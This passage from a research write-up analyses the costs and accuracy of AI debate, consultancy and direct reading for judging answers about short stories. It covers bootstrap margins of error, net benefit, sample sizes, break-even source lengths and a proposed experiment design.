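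A judge who gives probabilities can also adjust to unequal losses without extra human hours or model effort, by accepting an answer only when its probability is above L_A / (L_A + L_R), where L_A is the loss from a false acceptance and L_R is the loss from a false rejection. If a false acceptance is five times as bad as a false rejection, the cut-off is 83%. But the stated probabilities have to be trustworthy. In the human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time. Anyone using a cut-off should first check, on questions with known answers, how often an answer given a probability of 83% is right.

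### Resampling questions and judges together

Every measure so far needs a margin of error, and the bootstrap is a common way to get one. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure. After a few thousand draws, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the original figure is.

Drawing individual sessions at random treats them as independent, which they usually aren't. Nineteen people took part in Michael and colleagues' experiment, and their skill as judges varied a lot. The best two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged. A new team of judges could get quite a different average.

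Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, deals with data of this shape, such as film ratings by many customers. Here the customers correspond to judges and the films to questions. Let N be the number of sessions, and let σ_J², σ_Q² and σ_E² be the variance due to judges, questions and everything else. Let ν_J be the average number of sessions that have the same judge as a given session, counting the session itself, and ν_Q the equivalent for questions. The variance of the average is then

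(ν_J σ_J² + ν_Q σ_Q² + σ_E²) / N

The ordinary bootstrap gives roughly the same formula with ν_J and ν_Q replaced by 1, so it understates the uncertainty. The pigeonhole bootstrap samples judges and questions separately, and keeps the sessions in which a sampled judge judged a sampled question. It replaces ν_J and ν_Q with ν_J + 2 and ν_Q + 2 and triples σ_E², so it tends to overstate the uncertainty.

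For the 154 human debates, ν_J is at least 8.1, because there were at most 19 judges. If judges account for 5% of the variance, questions account for 10%, and ν_Q is 1.5, the correct margin of error is about 19% wider than the ordinary bootstrap gives. The pigeonhole bootstrap's margin would be 56% wider than the correct one, which is too cautious for such a small experiment. Owen mentions a correction that subtracts twice the ordinary bootstrap's variance from the pigeonhole variance. This gives the right answer in this example but can produce a negative variance in others.

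Comparing models can require a much larger budget when the same people rate several items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between two models using ratings of social media comments, which people had rated in batches of 20. Detecting a difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when the simulation treated each comment's raters as unrelated to the other comments' raters, and 2,500 when it kept the batches together.

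Whatever the method, each session's cost should stay paired with its verdict. Hard questions may take longer and also produce more mistakes, and resampling cost and verdict separately would hide that connection. If both protocols cover the same questions, the resampling should also keep the two protocols' results for each question together. Elasky and colleagues did this so that an unusually hard set of tasks would affect debate and consultancy alike.

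### Intervals for ratios and for net benefit

The incremental ratio is unstable when the difference in accuracy might be zero. In the example by Barr and colleagues, the 95% interval for the cost of a year of life runs from −$372,322 to $102,390, and the estimate of $348,000 appears to lie outside it. This happens because the treatment might not extend life. As the gain shrinks towards zero, the ratio grows without limit, and when the gain turns negative, so does the ratio.

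The time needed per extra correct answer is also uncertain in the human debates, because the accuracy difference is uncertain. Judges were right in about 130 of 154 debates and 71 of 96 consultancies, a difference of about 10 percentage points. Treating the sessions as independent gives a 95% interval from roughly zero to 21 points. If a debate takes half an hour more of people's time than a consultancy, an extra correct answer takes about 5 person-hours at the estimated difference, 2.4 at the top of the interval and 50 if the true difference is one point. If the true difference is zero, the added time produces no extra correct answers.

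A negative ratio is worse still, because it has two opposite meanings. The ratio is −50 minutes per extra correct answer if debate takes five minutes less than consultancy and is 10 points more accurate, but also if debate takes five minutes more and is 10 points less accurate.

Net benefit avoids these difficulties because it never divides by the difference in accuracy. *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria* notes that net benefit still ranks options sensibly when that difference is zero or changes sign. It is also easy to calculate. *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* calculates a net benefit for each patient and then compares the averages. In a debate experiment, each session would score V minus its cost if the judge was right, and 0 minus its cost if the judge was wrong. An ordinary regression on these scores can adjust for who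 the judge was.

The next table applies this to the human debates, still assuming a debate takes exactly half an hour more. V and net benefit are in person-hours, and everything in the table is calculated.

| Value of a correct answer | Debate's extra net benefit | 95% interval | Chance that debate is worth its extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | −0.2 | −0.5 to 0.1 | 12% |
| 5 hours | 0.0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 53% |
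| 10 hours | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.6 | 85% |
| 20 hours | 1.6 | −0.5 to 3.7 | 93% |

Every interval starts at −0.5 because, if debate is no more accurate, the project loses half an hour per question whatever a correct answer is worth. Plotting the last column against V gives what health economists call an acceptability curve. Barr and colleagues point out that this curve does not show how large the benefit is, so a study should also plot the net benefit and its interval.

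When many protocols are compared, the one with the highest estimate may still be unlikely to be the best. *Cost-Utility Analysis of Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis Strategies* (Dawoud, Wonderling and colleagues, 2018) compared 12 ways of preventing blood clots after knee replacements, as well as doing nothing. A foot pump had the highest net benefit, but only an 18% chance of being the most cost-effective option. Someone comparing a dozen versions of debate on a few hundred questions should expect similar results.

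### How many sessions a comparison needs

An experiment with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent sessions needed for each protocol is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For accuracies of 84% and 74%, this gives about 257 sessions per protocol. Michael and colleagues collected 154 debates and 96 consultancies. If those were the true accuracies, an experiment of that size had a calculated 46% chance of finding a significant difference. Their experiment did find one, but a repeat of the same size could easily miss it.

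At an estimated 2 person-hours per debate and 1.3 to 2.1 per consultancy, 257 sessions of each would take about 860 to 1,050 person-hours, not counting training or set-up. That is roughly twice the estimated 440 to 510 person-hours spent on the sessions actually collected.

Two changes to the design could reduce that number. If every judge worked equally under both protocols, differences in skill between judges would not be mistaken for a difference between the protocols. Using every question under both protocols, with different judges, would do the same for differences in difficulty. If a question's results under the two protocols had a correlation of 0.3, 181 questions would be enough. The reduction may be smaller in practice, because Michael and colleagues found no clear sign that the question strongly affected whether the judge was right.

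Showing that debate is worth its extra labour takes far more data than showing that it is more accurate. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 10 person-hours and a debate takes half an hour more than a consultancy. The 10-point gain in accuracy is then worth one hour per question, and subtracting the extra labour leaves half an hour. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many sessions, or about 1,030 per protocol, even if session length doesn't vary within a protocol. With debates at 2 hours and consultancies at 1.5, the experiment would take about 3,600 person-hours.

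## A worked comparison from published numbers

The story-reading experiments provide enough numbers to compare the human hours and model effort needed for a debate, a consultancy and simply reading the story. The first table shows which numbers are measurements, which are one researcher's recollections, and which few are assumptions.

### The inputs

The accuracies with human experts come from Michael and colleagues, those with model experts from Khan and colleagues, and the readers' score from Pang and colleagues.

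| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with human experts | Debate 84%, consultancy 74% | Measured |
| Accuracy with model experts | Debate 88%, consultancy 78% | Measured |
| Accuracy with neither expert nor story | 60% | Measured on separate questions |
| Accuracy of people who read the story | 89% | Measured on less filtered questions, as a vote of three readers |
| Highest accuracy the questions allow | 92.5% | Estimated from the debaters' own ratings |
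| Everyone's time for one human debate | 120 minutes | Recalled by an author |
| Time to read one story | 30 minutes | Recalled by an author |
| Judge's time with human experts | 20 minutes | Assumed |
| Human consultant's time | 60–105 minutes | Calculated from recalled and assumed figures |
| Judge's time with model experts | 9.3 minutes | Measured, but averaged over all protocols |
| Time to answer a question after reading | 1 minute | Calculated from readers' estimates |
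| Time to guess with neither expert nor story | 1 minute | Assumed |
| Hourly pay | Judges and readers $35, human experts $25 | Assumed, though model-debate judges did earn $35 |
| Computation for one model debate | $0.06 | Assumed, from the price of a debate about code |

The 89% is the accuracy of a majority vote, not of one person. Pang and colleagues had three new readers answer each of 367 four-option questions about 20 texts, and the majority answer was right on 89.1% of the HARD ones. If the readers' errors were independent, a single reader would be right only about 80% of the time. But the errors probably overlap a lot, because on easy and hard questions together the vote was right 93.5% of the time, and individual readers in the main data collection agreed with the official answer almost as often (91.2%).

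The debate experiments also made the questions easier by cutting the options to two and dropping every question that an unhurried reader had missed. Khan and colleagues expect people who read the stories behind their questions to score at least 89%. But the filter doesn't guarantee that a new reader would score 100%. If readers had a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, three readers would all be right on 73% of the questions, and a fourth would still miss 10% of those.

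The 92.5% is also approximate. The debaters rated 10% of the official answers completely ambiguous and about 3% wrong or probably wrong. A reader might score above this estimate by guessing what the question writer had in mind. A range of 89% to 92.5% seems reasonable for one reader, with 80% as a pessimistic case.

The recalled times are the weakest inputs. In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time AI saves, Lijo (2026) warns against using self-reports in place of observed times. In one study Lijo reanalyses, software developers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

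### The combined costs

All the minutes and prices below are calculated from the inputs, and so is the accuracy of three judges.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Judge-minutes | Expert-minutes | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, with neither expert nor story | 60% | 1 | 0 | $0.60 |
| Model consultancy | 78% | 9.3 | 0 | $5.40 |
| Model debate | 88% | 9.3 | 0 | $5.50 |
| Three judges, each with a new model debate | Up to 96% | 28 | 0 | $16.40 |
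| Human consultancy | 74% | 20 | 60–105 | $37–55 |
| Human debate | 84% | 20 | 100 | $53 |
| One reader, one question per story | 89–92.5% | 31 | 0 | $18 |
| One reader, four questions per story | 89–92.5% | 8.5 | 0 | $5 |

When all human labour is counted, reading beats human debate. A reader takes 31 minutes per question, about a quarter of the 120 person-minutes that a debate takes, and is more accurate. Even if the 89% accuracy requires a vote of three readers, they need 93 person-minutes, still less than one debate. Reading also beats human consultancy, which is less accurate than debate and takes 80 to 125 person-minutes.

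The gap widens when a reader answers several questions after reading a story once. A reader who answered 2.87 questions per story, the average number of human debates per story, would spend about 11.5 minutes on each question, a tenth of the labour of a debate. With 20 questions per story, the time per question falls to 2.5 minutes. Debaters can also reuse one reading for several questions, but they must write new speeches for each.

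### Why the short stories favour reading

This result does not show that debate is useless. The stories take half an hour to read, so a judge could read one instead of relying on a debate. The experimenters used short stories because every judgment requires experts who know the source and a judge who doesn't. If the source took a week to read, the debaters would need weeks of paid reading to produce a handful of data points.

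Debate is meant for sources that the judge can't read, and its results on short stories give some reason to hope that it would take little of the judge's time on such sources. Michael and colleagues found that human debaters quoted only 3.5% of the story on average, and consultants 5.8%, so the judges in debates reached 84% accuracy after seeing little of the text. If a much longer source needed about the same amount of quotation, the judge's time would hardly grow, while the time to read the source would grow with its length. The experiment did not test whether longer sources need more quotation.

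### One debate judge, three debate judges or one reader

Model debaters use no human expert time, so the totals are the same in the full-labour and judge-time accounts. A judge with a model debate takes 9.3 minutes and is right 88% of the time. A reader with one question to answer takes 21.7 minutes longer but makes 1 to 4.5 fewer errors per 100 questions.

The incremental cost, which Lijo calls the break-even cost of a defect, is 8 to 36 hours of judge time per extra correct answer. The debate is the better choice if a wrong answer would waste less than 8 hours of judge time, and reading the story is better if it would waste more than 36. In between, the choice depends on how accurate a single reader is. Human debate has no such figure in the full-labour account because it is both slower and less accurate than reading.

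Three debate judges take about 28 minutes in total, close to the reader's 31, and their calculated accuracy of 96% is higher than the reader's. Errors the judges share would lower that figure, though Khan and colleagues measured 95% to 98% with up to six votes. At similar total time, three debate judges therefore look at least competitive with one reader who has a single question to answer.

A reader who answers four questions about the same story needs 8.5 minutes per question, less than a single debate judge needs, and is slightly more accurate.

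In the money account, moving from a quick guess to a model debate costs about $17 per extra correct answer. Moving from one debate judge to three costs about $137, if three judges really reach 96%. Paying for a reader instead of one debate judge costs $280 to $1,300 per extra correct answer when each story has one question. Model consultancy is almost never the best choice at these prices, because debate is ten points more accurate and costs only about two cents more.

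The table omits the cheapest accurate option, which is to give the model the story and ask it for the answer. When Khan and colleagues did this with GPT-4-Turbo, it was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 76% when it judged debates without the story. Reading a 7,000-token story once costs about two cents at an assumed $3 per million tokens. The comparison excludes this option because the model represents a future system whose answers nobody can simply accept, but a project that already trusts its model on such questions should ask it directly.

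### How long the source must be

Suppose that a model debate always takes 9.3 minutes of the judge's time, however long the source is. Let L be the length of the source in words, a the reader's accuracy and V the value of a correct answer in minutes of judge time. With reading at 240 words per minute and one minute to answer, debate has the higher net benefit when

L > 240 × [8.3 + V × (a − 0.88)]

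| Value of a correct answer | Break-even length if the reader is right 89% of the time | If the reader is right 92.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed alone matters | 2,000 words | 2,000 words |
| 1 hour | 2,100 words | 2,600 words |
| 5 hours | 2,700 words | 5,200 words |
| 10 hours | 3,400 words | 8,500 words |
| 20 hours | 4,900 words | 15,000 words |

The stories average about 4,900 words, in the middle of these calculated lengths. If a correct answer is worth an hour, debate is the better use of a judge's time on a single question. If it is worth ten hours, the choice depends on the reader's accuracy.

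If one reading is used to answer q questions, these lengths are all multiplied by q, so a story with four questions would need to be at least 8,000 words long for debate to save any time. The recalled figure of 30 minutes per story implies a slower reading pace of about 160 words per minute, which would reduce every length by a third.

Human debate has no break-even length in the full-labour account if the debaters have not already read the source. Lengthening the source adds reading time for two debaters but for only one reader, so the extra hours that debate requires increase with the source's length.

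If the debaters already know the source, as two specialists in a field might, the recalled two hours fall to between 60 and 99 minutes, depending on how much of that time was reading. A human debate would then take less labour than reading the source if the source were longer than about 14,000 to 24,000 words. Debate is also less accurate than reading, so if a correct answer is worth ten person-hours, the break-even length rises to about 21,000 to 36,000 words. These figures assume that debate stays 84% accurate on a source several times longer than any in the experiment.

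### What an expert-hour may cost

Human debate may need more expert time than a single consultancy, so consultancy with several judges could be the better choice if the expert wage is high enough. If each of three judges gets a new consultation, debate is the better choice at any wage, because the three consultations take more judge time and more expert time than one debate and are slightly less accurate.

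Sharing one consultancy transcript among three judges is a stronger rival. It takes 60 judge-minutes and x expert-minutes, and its calculated accuracy is 80%. Let w_J be the judge's hourly wage and V the value of a correct answer in dollars. Debate loses once the expert's hourly wage exceeds

(40 × w_J + 2.4 × V) / (100 − x)

The 40 is the number of judge-minutes debate saves, and the 2.4 comes from its four-point lead in accuracy. The next table uses a judge's wage of $35 an hour.

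| Consultant's time | Highest expert wage at which debate wins, on cost alone | If a correct answer is worth $350 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | $35 | $56 |
| 75 minutes | $56 | $90 |
| 105 minutes | No limit | No limit |

At $25 an hour for student debaters or freelance writers, debate wins in every row. At $125 an hour, the rate JudgmentBench used for most of its lawyers' time, the shared consultancy wins unless the consultant needs about as long as two debaters do.

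If shared mistakes lowered the vote's accuracy from 80% to 77%, the $56 in the top row would rise to $72, and a lawyer's time would still be too expensive.

### Which inputs change the ranking

The next table varies one input at a time. The ranges are judgments about what is plausible, not confidence intervals.

| Input | Starting value | Range | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-hours per human debate | 2 | 1–4 | Nothing, since reading still takes less labour |
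| Accuracy of one reader | 89% | 80–92.5% | Below 88%, one model-debate judge is both faster and more accurate than a reader with one question |
| Questions per story | 1 | 1–20 | From four upwards, a reader takes less time than one model-debate judge |
| Time to read the story | 30 minutes | 20–40 | Below 27 minutes, one reader takes less time than three debate judges |
| Judge's time per model debate | 9.3 minutes | 6–15 | Above 10.3 minutes, three debate judges take longer than one reader |
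| Accuracy gained from three votes | 8 points | 0–8 | Below 1 to 4.5 points, three debate judges are no more accurate than a reader |
| Consultancy's length relative to debate | Equal | 50–100% | Below 74%, model consultancy gains more over a coin flip per judge-hour than debate |
| Computation per model debate | $0.06 | $0.06–6 | Above about $0.60, three debates cost more than one reader |

The full-labour result is very stable. If we use the pessimistic estimate of 80% accuracy for a reader, human debate is four points more accurate but takes 89 more person-minutes per question, or 37 person-hours per extra correct answer. If every judge reached the 92.5% ceiling and readers stayed at 89%, an extra correct answer would still take about 42 person-hours.

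The comparison between three debate judges and one reader is fragile. If each debate took a minute longer, the judges would lose their advantage in time, and the 9.3-minute average could easily be off by that much for debates because it covers every protocol. If debates take 15 minutes each and voting adds only two points, three judges need 45 minutes to reach 90%. If debates take 6 minutes each and voting adds its full gain, they need 18 minutes to reach 96%.

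Khan and colleagues' system could generate 288 candidate speeches per debate. The high end of the computation range applies if each one required a separate reading of the story. At $3 per million tokens, the reading alone would then cost about $6, which is more than the cost of the judge's time. With only one draft per speech, reading the story would cost about 13 cents.

Consultancy gains 28 percentage points over a coin flip, and debate gains 38. Consultancy therefore gains more per judge-hour only if it takes less than 74% as long as debate, and nobody has published how long it takes on these stories. Gain per judge-hour matters only when there are more questions than judges have time for. In that case, guessing is also an option, since a one-minute guess with 60% accuracy gains more per hour than either method, though two in five answers would be wrong.

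### Limits on comparing the studies

Several rows of the combined table come from different questions and people. Khan and colleagues' stricter filter may explain part of the gap between 88% and 84%, so the gap is poor evidence that model debaters help judges more than human debaters do.

The people also differed in experience and selection. The human debates used a university debate team and the researchers as judges. The model debates used paid annotators, screened for how well they agreed with one another and explained their answers. The readers were crowdworkers, and only 45 of 148 had passed a reading test. An ordinary employee might do worse in any of these roles, and the drop might not be the same in each.

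The comparisons within each study are safer. In both experiments, debate beat consultancy on the same pool of questions, although the human-debate study did not fully balance who took part under each protocol. No study had the same people judge debates and read the stories, so the most important comparison in this section is between the least closely matched groups.

### An experiment that would replace the assumptions

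One experiment could measure most of the assumed and recalled inputs. Its design should include the following:

1. Have the same judges read some sources themselves and judge model debates about others. Add open consultancy and a version with quotations but no arguments. A smaller set of human debates would provide the missing expert-hours.
2. Rotate the order. Khan and colleagues used a Latin square, a grid that varies which questions each judge gets under each protocol. Rahman and colleagues ran all their consultancies before their debates, which mixed the effect of practice with the effect of the protocol.
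3. Use sources of several lengths, and have some readers answer one question per source and others answer several. This would test the break-even lengths directly.
4. Choose the questions with one group of readers and measure reading accuracy with another.
5. Assign at least three judges to each question, with a shared transcript for half the panels and new transcripts for the rest.
6. Tell judges the same thing about how reliable the experts are and what a mistake costs. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer checked nine figures in each of 40 drafts, of which 30% contained an error. When told that the error rate was 3%, it checked about seven fewer figures per draft and let errors through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may react less sharply, but their effort probably depends on such information too.
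7. Avoid a time limit that cuts judges off, unless the limit is itself the budget under test.

The log should have one row per session, with the judge, question, source, protocol, final probability and correct answer. Each row also needs the judge's active minutes, waiting time and time spent writing explanations. For human experts, the log should record reading time once per source and writing time for every speech. For models, it should record the tokens each model read and wrote, including rejected drafts.

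The published report should then give:

1. Mean judge-hours, expert-hours and computation per question, in separate columns. It should also say how it averaged any ratio of times. Lijo shows that the same 246 software tasks support a slowdown of 19% or 24% with AI, depending on whether the analyst averages proportional changes or compares total hours.
2. Accuracy for each protocol, split by whether the expert defended the right answer, with the number of wrong answers that judges accepted and right ones that they rejected.
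3. The cost of an error at which the preferred protocol changes, for every pair where one is faster and the other more accurate.
4. Intervals that allow for repeated work by the same judges. In Lijo's simulations with 16 workers, a bootstrap that treated tasks as independent produced nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value only 88% of the time. A method that left out one worker at a time reached 95%.
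5. One-off costs such as training and software, with the number of questions they served.
6. The full instructions and prompts. For instance, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tells its model judge to probe reasoning it believes is flawed, and a different instruction could change both the length and the accuracy of a consultancy.

The central comparison would be affordable. Distinguishing 88% accuracy from 92.5% at 80% power takes about 678 independent sessions per arm. At 9.3 minutes per debate and 31 per reading, the two arms work out to 455 judge-hours, or about $16,000 at $35 an hour. Khan and colleagues' annotators spent more than twice as many hours. With 21 judges, each would need about 65 different stories, fewer than the 200 that passed the existing filters.
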